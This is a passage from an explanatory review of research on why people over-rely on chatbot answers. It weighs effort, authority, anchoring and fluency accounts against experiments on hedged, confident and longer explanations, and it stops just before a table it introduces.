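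This account only requires people to treat a machine's advice roughly as they treat a human expert's. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast and then revised it after seeing advice. They gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from an "enterprise AI", 0.55 to a "personal AI" and 0.55 to a human expert. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that these weights may not really differ, so people seem to have treated the AI roughly as they treated an expert.

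A high opinion of an adviser does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and chatbots shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. This is only weak evidence against the authority account, because human advice had no detectable effect either, and people may not think that expertise should settle how much they give to charity.

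A chatbot's users can rarely judge its expertise directly, so they may go by how confident it sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic and first studied it in human advisers. Price et al. (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme estimates than the results justified. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed and, in the third experiment, how many correct judgements students thought the advisers had made.

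The authority account therefore predicts that confident wording, such as "You definitely have to give 30 days' notice," should make the tenant more likely to accept the answer, less likely to open the lease and more sure that she is right. An explanation should have the same effects, because it displays knowledge, unless she knows enough to spot a mistake in it. Ease of reading should have a weaker effect in the same direction. Oppenheimer's experiments with needlessly long words suggest that people judge an author to be less intelligent when a text is harder to read, which also makes the author seem less of an expert.

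### Anchoring

According to the anchoring account, seeing an answer first pulls people's own judgement towards it. In the classic experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for people who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes anchoring as one of the most widely replicated findings in research on human decisions.

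Tversky and Kahneman found that a number from a wheel of fortune shifted people's estimates of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. People had no reason to treat the wheel as an expert, so an anchor can work without authority. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, which is hard to explain if the only cause is lack of effort.

The account does require the number to come early enough to affect the person's thinking. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a number either before or after some background information, then made an estimate. When the number came first, their estimates were on average 51% as far from it as the true value was. When it came after the background, the figure was 68%, so the number influenced them less. The paper gives the size of this difference as d = 0.52, but the averages and standard deviations it reports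 imply about 0.8. A tenant who reads her lease and then asks the chatbot should be less swayed by its answer than one who asks first.

If a random number works as an anchor, wording should hardly matter. The tenant has seen the number 30 however fluently or confidently the answer was worded. The simplest version of the account therefore predicts that neither ease of reading nor expressed confidence will affect whether people accept the answer, whether they check it or how confident they feel. An explanation might still strengthen the anchor by bringing to mind other things that fit the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention earlier proposals that explanations anchor people to an AI's prediction in this way.

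Anchoring could also persist after someone checks the answer. A tenant with 30 days in mind might find a badly drafted clause that mentions both 30 and 60 days, and decide that the 60 must apply to someone else. But the account is easiest to apply to numerical estimates, where someone can settle on a number between 30 and 60. It is less clear what anchoring means for many of the questions people ask chatbots, such as yes-or-no questions, which have no halfway answer.

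### Fluency

According to the fluency account, people accept advice because they mistake the ease of reading it for a sign that it is true. The effort account is instead about how much work it takes to check the advice. For example, "You have to give 30 days' notice" is very easy to read but takes an hour to check.

The fluency account predicts that the tenant would have been less likely to believe the chatbot if it had written, "Notice of a length of 30 days is what you have to give." The smoother version should make her accept the error more often, feel surer of it and check it less because she has fewer doubts.

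Adding "definitely" should make little difference, because it is one common word and the sentence stays easy to read. An explanation could again have either effect. It gives her more to read, but it may also bring the relevant ideas to mind and make the claim easier to grasp.

### The predictions compared

The table lists what each account predicts for a wrong answer when only one property of the text changes.

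| Change to the answer | Account | Wrong answers accepted | Checking | Felt confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to read | Effort | Slightly fewer | Slightly more | Little change |
| | Authority | Slightly more | Slightly less | Slightly higher |
| | Anchoring | No change | No change | No change |
| | Fluency | More | Less | Higher |
| More confident | Effort | No change, or more | No change, or less | No change, or higher |
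| | Authority | More | Less | Higher |
| | Anchoring | No change | No change | No change |
| | Fluency | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Longer and better explained | Effort | More or fewer | Less or more | Higher or lower |
| | Authority | More | Less | Higher |
| | Anchoring | No change, or more | No change | No change, or higher |
| | Fluency | More or fewer | Less or more | Higher or lower |

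Explanations are the least useful of the three changes for telling the accounts apart. If people accept more errors when an answer is long and well explained, any of the four accounts could explain the result. If they accept fewer, that would count against authority and anchoring, but effort or fluency could still explain it.

Varying how confident an answer sounds helps distinguish the authority account from the fluency account. Confident wording should increase reliance a lot if people judge expertise by tone, but hardly at all if they respond only to ease of reading. A strong effect would therefore support the authority account, although a wish to save effort could also contribute if a confident tone makes checking seem unnecessary.

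The effort and fluency accounts predict opposite effects of making an answer easier to read. The authority and fluency accounts predict effects in the same direction and differ only in the expected size. A reader may accept a clear sentence because it feels true or because its author seems clever, but the resulting behavior is the same.

The accounts also make different predictions about right answers. If a chatbot is equally smooth and confident whether it is right or wrong, then authority, anchoring and fluency should all raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as the polished style did in the invented 100-answer example. Making answers easier to check should have a different effect, because checking exposes wrong answers and confirms right ones. If an explanation makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, it has probably helped them check.

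### What should switch each effect off

Each account also implies a condition under which its effect should disappear. For the effort account, that condition is easy checking or high stakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues made checking extremely easy by colouring the AI's route blue from the point where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group was tiny and the blue line practically marked the mistake for them. A chatbot could make checking somewhat easier by quoting the sentence of the lease that its answer depends on.

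Raising the stakes is a better way to separate the effort explanation from the authority one. If a mistake would cost the tenant $2,000 instead of $1,000, checking is worth $90 to her, so she should read the lease. But if she thinks the chatbot is the better judge, higher stakes give her no reason to prefer her own opinion. People facing a serious lawsuit, for example, are more inclined to listen to a lawyer. In the maze and film-trivia experiments, paying people made them less likely to follow wrong advice, which favours the effort explanation. But even with payment and feedback, the people Shaw and Nave studied followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they received.

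The effect of authority should disappear when people know that the source is unreliable. The best evidence comes from two experiments on courtroom witnesses in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007). *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the first, in which 48 students read one of four versions of a transcript. They found the witness more credible when she was absolutely sure than when she admitted to being uncertain. But when the transcript also showed that she had got a time wrong, they found her less credible if she had been sure than if she had been uncertain. The second experiment, in which 103 people compared two witnesses to a car accident, showed the same reversal.

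In later experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney again had people choose between two witnesses to a car accident. They concluded that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy only when they have no better information. Once people learn how well a witness's confidence matches the facts, they judge by that instead. An assured tone should therefore make users trust a chatbot more until they catch an error, and then damage that trust more than a hesitant tone would. But users may take months to catch an error. The tenant, for example, may not learn that the chatbot was wrong until her landlord objects to the short notice.

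The anchoring explanation depends on whether people have already formed their own answer. The evidence suggests that doing so at most weakens the effect of advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case by themselves, saw an AI's recommendation and then assessed the case again. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.51 and seemed to lean on it more under time pressure, whether it would improve their first assessment or make it worse.

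The paper treats this as anchoring, but moving about halfway towards advice can also be sensible. The average of two independent estimates is often more accurate than either one, so an expert who respects the AI might choose to average its estimate with their own. A weight of 0.51 could therefore reflect authority as easily as anchoring. The experts moved towards bad advice as well as good, which seems less sensible, although they may have had no way to tell the two apart.

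The effect of fluency should disappear when people recognise why an answer feels easy to read. In Mohsenin and Munz's experiment, a warning about a hard-to-read font similarly weakened the font's influence. The tenant could remind herself that chatbots write smoothly whether or not they are right. But this would also remind her that the chatbot makes mistakes, so if she became more sceptical, it might be because she saw the chatbot as less of an authority, not because she discounted its fluency.

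Most of the other conditions also affect more than one possible cause. Asking the tenant to guess the notice period first should protect her from anchoring, but it also lets her check the chatbot's answer against her own with little effort. Telling her that the chatbot often misreads leases weakens its authority, but it also raises p in the formula, which makes a check more worthwhile. Skitka found that students who learned about the typical errors people make with automated aids obeyed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, while those with ordinary training obeyed 3.84. The first group may have trusted the aid less, or they may have decided that looking at the gauges was worth the trouble.

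Observing whether people check an aid's advice only partly separates these explanations. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways people come to follow a wrong aid. Some never look at the evidence against it, some look and then discount what they see, and some look without taking it in. The first fits the effort account best, but it could also fit authority, since someone who fully trusts an expert has no reason to check. The second fits authority or anchoring, but a log of clicks would not distinguish it from the third, since people in both groups open the evidence.

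The accounts may describe successive steps of one process. Shaw and Nave suggest that people treat a chatbot's fluent, confident answers as authoritative and therefore scrutinise them less, a shift they describe as more than "mere effort saving". If they are right, knowing that a chatbot is unreliable would also remove the effect of its fluency, because its answers would no longer seem authoritative. But their experiments did not vary how the chatbot worded its answers, so they cannot show whether fluency contributes to this effect.

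## Experiments on confident and hedged wording

People rely on a chatbot's answer much less when it opens with a hedge. Strengtheners, or words that express certainty, make far less difference because people already treat a plain statement as confident. Experiments on hedges and strengtheners can help distinguish the authority account, which predicts that expressed confidence has a large effect, from the fluency account, which predicts hardly any. Most of this work began with two experiments published in 2024.

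### Reliance on a phrase alone

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had 25 people play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries. The players saw each question and only the beginning of an AI agent's reply, then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. They relied on the answer 89.4% of the time when the reply began with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain it's...", 86.3% of the time when it began with a plain statement and 9.5% of the time when it began with a hedge.

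Reliance rose with the strength of the phrase, from 16% for "Maybe it's" to 44% for "I think it's", 64% for "I'm fairly certain it's" and 84% for "Undoubtedly it's".

The authority account fits these differences, since players seem to have judged how much the agent knew by how sure it sounded. Anchoring cannot explain them, because the players had no answer to be drawn towards. Fluency cannot explain them either, because "I'm 100% certain it's" and "I'm not 100% certain, maybe it's" use nearly the same words and are about equally easy to read, but players relied on the first 96% of the time and the second 8% of the time.

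But the design makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The players knew almost nothing about the capitals and could not see the answers, so they had little besides the opening phrase to judge by. The experiment therefore measured how people interpret the phrases, not how much a phrase sways someone who can also read the answer, compare it with what they know and open a link.

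### Hedges on medical answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a more realistic setting. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer from memory, and let them use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers with links from a fictional search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The answers were wrong for four of the eight questions.

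One of these three groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half the answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge instead of the original "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

People who saw no hedges agreed with the system 80.9% of the time. First-person hedges significantly lowered the rate to 74.8%. With impersonal hedges it was 77.6%, which was not significantly lower than with no hedges. People without AI gave the same answer as the system 58.4% of the time, which means that much of the agreement in the other groups was not reliance.

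People's overall accuracy was 63.9% when the system gave answers without hedges, 72.8% with first-person hedges and 67.9% with impersonal hedges, though the gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because half of the system's answers were wrong. The table separates the questions the system got right from those it got wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly when the system was wrong had given the same answer as the system. The last column shows how much more often people agreed with the system when it was right than when it was wrong.

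| Group and type of answer | Accuracy when the system was right | Accuracy when the system was wrong | Gap in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 42.6 points |
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% | 27.6 points |
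| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% | 31.1 points |

In both groups, hedging an answer reduced people's accuracy somewhat when the system was right and increased it by more when the system was wrong. This seems odd at first, because the researchers placed the hedges at random. A hedge therefore gave no information about whether the answer was correct, and someone who simply trusted hedged answers less would have rejected right and wrong ones alike.

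The most likely explanation is that hedges prompted people to check the answers. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. In the impersonal group, they spent 2.23 minutes on questions with hedged answers and 1.84 minutes on the others. This favours the effort account, since a hedge can make a check seem worthwhile. But Kim and colleagues had not planned in advance to analyse right and wrong answers separately, and the gap improved by only about 5 and 4 points.

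Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group seems to reverse the result on pronouns. Impersonal hedges cut agreement significantly, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while first-person hedges cut it only from 79.5% to 73.4%, which could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a first-person hedge makes people doubt the whole system, including its unhedged answers, while an impersonal hedge makes them doubt only the answer it introduces. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system again. These findings would fit the authority account, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in overall agreement, so the evidence that the pronoun matters is weak.

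People's reports of checking were also unreliable in the study. They said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, but they clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the links' titles as reading the sources.

Later experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, published in 2025, agree that hedges lower people's confidence in an answer.

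### The same phrase from different systems

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, found that the same phrase can have different effects, which suggests that people don't judge expertise only by tone. They had 50 people play the capitals game with two agents, again with the answers hidden. Both agents used moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one mixed them with strengtheners and the other with hedges.

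People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57.4% of the time when the unsure agent did. Yet they rated the confident agent as more competent (3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.45), and 74% were willing to work with it again, compared with 39.8% for the unsure agent.

This fits poorly with the simplest version of the authority account, which predicts that people rely more on the agent that seems more competent. People apparently judged each phrase against the others they had seen from the same agent. "I'm pretty sure" was weak wording for the confident agent but strong for the unsure one.

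Two other experiments in *REL-A.I* fit the authority account better. In one, an agent began half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", which raised reliance by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Reliance rose most among people who thought the greeting agent was more competent. This is only a correlation, so people who relied on the agent more may have rated it more highly as a result. In the other experiment, people relied on moderate phrases 58.5% of the time for college mathematics questions and 49.6% of the time for law questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of AI as a machine that is good at calculating. If so, reliance depends partly on what people believed about computers before they read the answer.

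### The same speaker in two languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) used the same kind of game to test whether hedges mean the same thing in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. On average across the four languages, participants relied on strengtheners 65% of the time, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

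Bilingual speakers of Japanese were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more often in everyday speech, so a Japanese hedge may be a weaker sign of doubt. Ease of reading is a less likely explanation, because it should also have led French and German speakers to rely more on answers in their own languages. They relied on hedged answers about equally in both languages, and slightly less on plain statements in French and German than in English.

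Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often people would be misled by a confident error:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

In English, people relied on 66.34% of GPT-4o's strengtheners (phrases that express confidence), and 11.26% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives an overreliance risk of 7.47% (0.6634 × 0.1126). In Japanese, the risk is 11.72% (0.7891 × 0.1485).

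Multiplying the two shares assumes that people rely on wrong confident answers as often as on right ones. This had to be true in the game, where nobody saw the answers, but it is less likely in ordinary use. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who saw answers without hedges agreed with 88.5% of right answers but only 67.0% of wrong ones. If English speakers relied on only half of GPT-4o's confident errors, the risk would be 0.50 × 0.1126, or 5.63%.

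The error rates and reliance rates also come from different questions, the first from a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects and the second from geography trivia. People might be more or less cautious about the subjects where the model makes most of its mistakes than they are about geography.

Finally, the 7.47% risk applies only to confident answers. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty, it used strengtheners in 42% of its English answers. Confident errors that people rely on would then make up about 3% of all its answers (0.42 × 7.47%). The estimate also leaves out errors in plain statements. These statements are much more common in practice because chatbots rarely add strengtheners unprompted.

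### Why plain statements do so well

Plain statements do not fit well with the simple rule that people rely more on answers that sound more confident. They contain no claim of certainty, so under this rule they should fall somewhere between hedges and strengtheners. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on plain statements almost as much as on strengtheners. Rathi and colleagues report that people relied on plain statements even more. They cite *REL-A.I* as further support, but its three main experiments did not include plain statements.

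Strengtheners may add so little partly because people hear a plain statement as fully confident. Someone who says "The meeting is at three" is already vouching for the time, so adding "definitely" can hardly make the claim stronger. This would not explain why strengtheners might reduce reliance.

A strengthener may backfire because it raises a doubt that the reader did not have. People rarely say "I am certain that Paris is the capital of France", so a reader who sees such a phrase may wonder why the writer is insisting. It can also sound like a sales pitch. This effect is compatible with the authority account if people associate calm, direct wording with experts and insistence with bluffing.

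Fluency, or ease of reading, could explain at most the small differences in reliance between plain statements and those with strengtheners. Plain statements are shorter and easier to read, but strengtheners and hedges both add words, so if fluency caused the differences, people would rely on the two to a similar degree. In the first capitals game, reliance on them differed by about 80 percentage points.

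Zhou and colleagues found a similar preference for plain wording in datasets where people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. People chose plain replies 9% more often than replies with strengtheners, and chose replies with hedges 9% less often than plain ones. Developers train chatbots on such choices, and the researchers argue that this discourages hedging. They also gave exam questions to nine models from 2023 without asking about certainty, and only about 5% of the answers contained a hedge or a strengthener.

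Rathi and colleagues cite *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, as evidence that expressing a medium level of uncertainty increases trust. This also conflicts with the simple rule that more confident wording leads to more reliance, although more trust need not mean more reliance. A chatbot that expresses some doubt may seem more honest or better calibrated than one that never does.

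If people rely on plain statements nearly as much as on statements with strengtheners, removing words like "definitely" from a chatbot's answers would do little to reduce overreliance. Adding hedges would reduce it much more, but the ratings suggest that users would like the answers less.

### Confident tone and the search for errors

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied whether tone affects how closely people examine an explanation. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in other cases the researchers had removed a step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" for a hedged version and "definitely" for a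 confident one.

| Tone | Flagged an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The confident tone made people significantly less likely to flag an error but left agreement and trust almost unchanged. This result does not fit the authority account well, because people should have trusted the AI more if confident wording made it seem more expert. The effort account fits better, because confident wording could make careful reading seem unnecessary.

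The figures for flagged errors seem to include the sound explanations, because they average about 46% across the three tones, whereas people flagged an error in about 58% of the flawed explanations. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms. A confident tone could make people less inclined to report errors in general without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

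The study found no change in agreement, but its results are compatible with a small effect of tone on acceptance. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the flaw rated their agreement at 4.08 on average, compared with 3.30 for those who caught it. Even if missing the flaw caused this whole 0.78-point difference, a drop of 6.5 percentage points in detection would raise average agreement by only 0.05 points, far too little for this study to detect.

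The subject matter may also have limited the effect. People have their own views about right and wrong, so they may see no reason to defer to a machine on a moral question, however confident its wording. They might defer more on a question about drug doses.

### Hedges in the right and the wrong places

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, but a useful chatbot would hedge mainly when it is likely to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much the placement matters. Its 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which pieces to place in a puzzle. After each move, participants judged whether the AI had picked the intended piece and said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right about 36% of the time.

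One group read the AI's original messages, which were often vague. Three groups read versions that also described the chosen piece precisely. For one of these groups, the researchers added hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For another, they added hedges wherever the AI's uncertainty was high. They measured this uncertainty by asking the AI to divide its belief among all the available pieces and calculating how widely the belief was spread. A fifth group read the original messages but could see the board.

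| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, hedges placed by the AI's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and visible board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. When hedges appeared only on wrong moves, people told the two apart about as well as those who could see the board. They accepted 34% of the wrong moves that had a hedge, while people who read the same descriptions without hedges accepted 59%.

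Hedges placed according to the AI's own uncertainty worked much less well. People accepted 41% of the wrong moves these hedges marked, compared with 57% without hedges, a difference that could be due to chance. With only about 42 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. But the hedges also marked some right moves, and people accepted those 49% of the time instead of 87%.

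The problem was which moves were hedged, since both kinds of hedge made the AI sound equally unsure. Of the 42 moves hedged because of the AI's uncertainty, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all moves in the study were wrong, so these hedges were hardly more informative than random ones.

Kim and colleagues' random hedges seemed to help, probably because their participants could search the internet, so even an uninformative hedge could lead them to the right answer. Participants in the puzzle study could say they would ask the AI to explain itself, but they never received a reply. People who cannot check an answer can only take a hedge at face value, so it helps them only if the answer is likely to be wrong. This difference again favours the effort account, although the two studies also differed in many other ways.

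The researchers could place the hedges perfectly only because they knew which moves were wrong. No chatbot could do the same, so the result shows only what is possible in principle. Participants also judged recordings and faced no consequences for accepting a bad move.

### Highlighting and disclaimers

Designers can mark doubt without changing the wording of an answer. Kim and colleagues describe two earlier experiments, one on computer code and one on web search, that highlighted the parts of a model's output most likely to be wrong. They consider highlighting promising, particularly when the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated. When an answer contains several claims, highlighting has an advantage over an opening hedge because it can direct the reader to the doubtful one. But a highlight on the wrong sentence, like a misplaced hedge, draws attention away from the actual error.

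A standing disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears with every answer, so nobody has to decide which answers need a warning. But because it applies equally to all of them, it can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it leads them to check. In the closest older research, Skitka found that adding "Verify" to every instruction from a simulated cockpit aid did not reduce errors.

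People may also start to treat hedges as disclaimers. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system sometimes expressed uncertainty, most said it had trouble answering the question. A few thought it was trying to avoid liability, or that its makers had programmed it to add a caveat to medical advice. Someone who believes either of these explanations has little reason to be more careful with a hedged answer than with any other.

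### When the system gives no answer

A system can also withhold its answer when it is unsure, which researchers call abstention. If the answers it withholds are mostly wrong, people have fewer wrong answers to rely on. But abstention may also change how people treat the answers the system does give.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. People chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. For the other, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions out of the first six. The researchers told this group that the AI gave recommendations when its input was judged to be beneficial. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

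The effect depended on how people rated their own financial expertise. Among those who rated it highly, 53.3% accepted the later advice if the AI had sometimes given no advice, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was slightly lower if the AI had sometimes given no advice (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but this difference could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the increase to a lighter mental burden, because confident people find it tiring to keep comparing the AI's advice with their own judgement. This would be a form of the effort account. Another explanation, based on the authority account, is that people may respect an adviser more when it is said to speak only when it has something useful to contribute.

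The comparison group may also have lost patience because, on two decisions, the AI recommended an alternative to whichever good option they had already picked, even though both were equally good. Some of the difference might come from that unhelpful advice rather than from the silence.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting it was never overreliance. But the silences were random and unrelated to the quality of the remaining advice. If a chatbot also abstained at random and its answers were often wrong, the same increase in acceptance would lead confident users to accept more errors.

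### Whether it is a mistake to heed a hedge

Relying less on a hedged answer is not necessarily a bias. "I'm not sure, but I think the Suez Canal opened in 1871" makes a weaker claim than "The Suez Canal opened in 1871", so a reader who is more doubtful after the first sentence has understood it. On this view, the experiments with hedges test how people respond to what an answer claims, and they provide little evidence about whether its style misleads them.

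The capitals game shows that relying on confident answers can be reasonable. In its later versions, players saw the full answers and learned after each question whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and got nothing for looking the answer up. When Zhou and colleagues prompted the 2023 models to express their certainty, 53% of answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of those with hedges. At those rates, relying on a confident answer would gain an average of 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06 points, and relying on a hedged one would lose 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 points. The best policy would be to rely on answers with strengtheners and look up the rest, which is roughly what people did.

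People also learn quickly when the wording predicts whether an answer is right. In one version, every answer with a strengthener was right and every answer with a hedge was wrong, and players made the better choice 97% of the time over 50 questions.

In another version, five of the first 20 answers were confident errors, and players relied on these errors 73% of the time. Zhou and colleagues rightly call this overreliance, but about two-thirds of the confident answers in those rounds were right. A player who could not tell the right ones from the wrong ones would have earned the most points by relying on every confident answer.

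The players' choices in the later rounds are harder to defend. After the five confident errors, the wording correctly signaled whether each of the remaining 30 answers was right, but players made the better choice only 86% of the time. Players who had instead seen five right answers with hedges recovered almost completely, to 98%. Lasting suspicion after the confident errors may still be sensible, because the players did not know that the agent had stopped making them.

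It would be a clearer case of bias if the wording affected people even when they had better evidence in front of them. Of these experiments, Park and colleagues' comes closest to showing this. Their participants could find a contradiction by reading the explanation, and the word "definitely" did not resolve it, yet people who read the confident version reported fewer errors. Even so, someone with limited time might reasonably read confident explanations less closely if such explanations had usually been sound.

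## Experiments on length and explanation

People tend to believe an answer more when it is longer or comes with reasons, even if it is wrong. This effect matters more in practice than that of words such as "definitely", because chatbots explain most of their answers unprompted and seldom use such words. In the experiments below, an explanation is any text that supports an answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached that answer. A model can easily write one for a wrong answer.

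### Longer answers and felt confidence

The most direct test of length comes from Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people language models' answers to exam or trivia questions. Each person saw 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was right.

Of these people, 122 read the models' ordinary explanations. The other 179 read versions that combined three levels of stated certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. For one of the models, GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest versions had a median of 9 words and gave only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", without reasons.

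Stated certainty strongly affected people's confidence in the answers, as in the experiments on hedges. Explanations also raised confidence, and long ones raised it more than short ones.

The extra text in long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statement of certainty, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

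Both scores are low partly because the researchers varied the stated certainty regardless of whether the answer was right. But people did little better with the ordinary explanations, where the AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that readers could not get from the explanations.

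The versions also differed in more than length. The researchers produced them by prompting the models, and the prompt for the unsure versions asked the model to explain why it was not sure. One short version, for a question about two colliding carts, begins with doubt about the model's answer, velocity, and ends with the claim that a different option is correct. The increase from 9 words to 34 also adds a reason where there was none, so only the increase from 34 to 115 tests the effect of more explanation.

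The experiment also measured belief rather than reliance. For the exam questions, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's and chose the same one 82% of the time, but the paper does not break this figure down by length.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a sign of accuracy. With human speakers, this might be a reasonable thing to do. Someone who knows no physics would struggle to write 115 words about colliding carts. But a language model can produce 115 words about anything, and the length of its text seems to be a poor sign that it is right:

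- *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) reports that four older models were less certain when they gave longer responses.
- *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that one small model's longer reasoning tended to end in wrong answers, because the model wrote more about harder problems. When the researchers compared reasoning that followed the same plan at different lengths, length had almost no relation to accuracy in models trained to reason.

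Neither paper studied explanations that a model shortens or lengthens on request, but both give readers reason not to assume that a long answer is well informed.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also asked what would happen if the wording reflected the model's own confidence, with "I am not sure" for low confidence and "I am sure" for high. They answered this using only the ratings they already had where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, so nobody used such a system.

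In this subset, the AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, depending on the model. Calibration also improved. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between people's confidence and the actual share of right answers fell from 26 percentage points with ordinary explanations to 15 with matched wording. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results on the same data. But averaging over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 still gave an AUC of 0.65 and a gap of 20 points, both better than with ordinary explanations.

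Yet people's own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but did not know enough to replace it with a better one. Across the exam-question experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overrode the model, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Better calibration is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or leave the question open.

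Steyvers and colleagues released their study in 2024 and published it in a journal in 2025, but the models they tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old. These models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, though the researchers had deliberately included many that were difficult for the models. The effect of length may well persist with newer models, since it depends mainly on readers. The benefit of matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence depends on how well that confidence predicts errors, so it could be larger or smaller with current models.

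### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both how people used a chatbot's answers and how they felt about them. They had 308 people answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and participants never learned whether an answer was correct. Its replies came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

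The last column of the table is the average of people's accuracy when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

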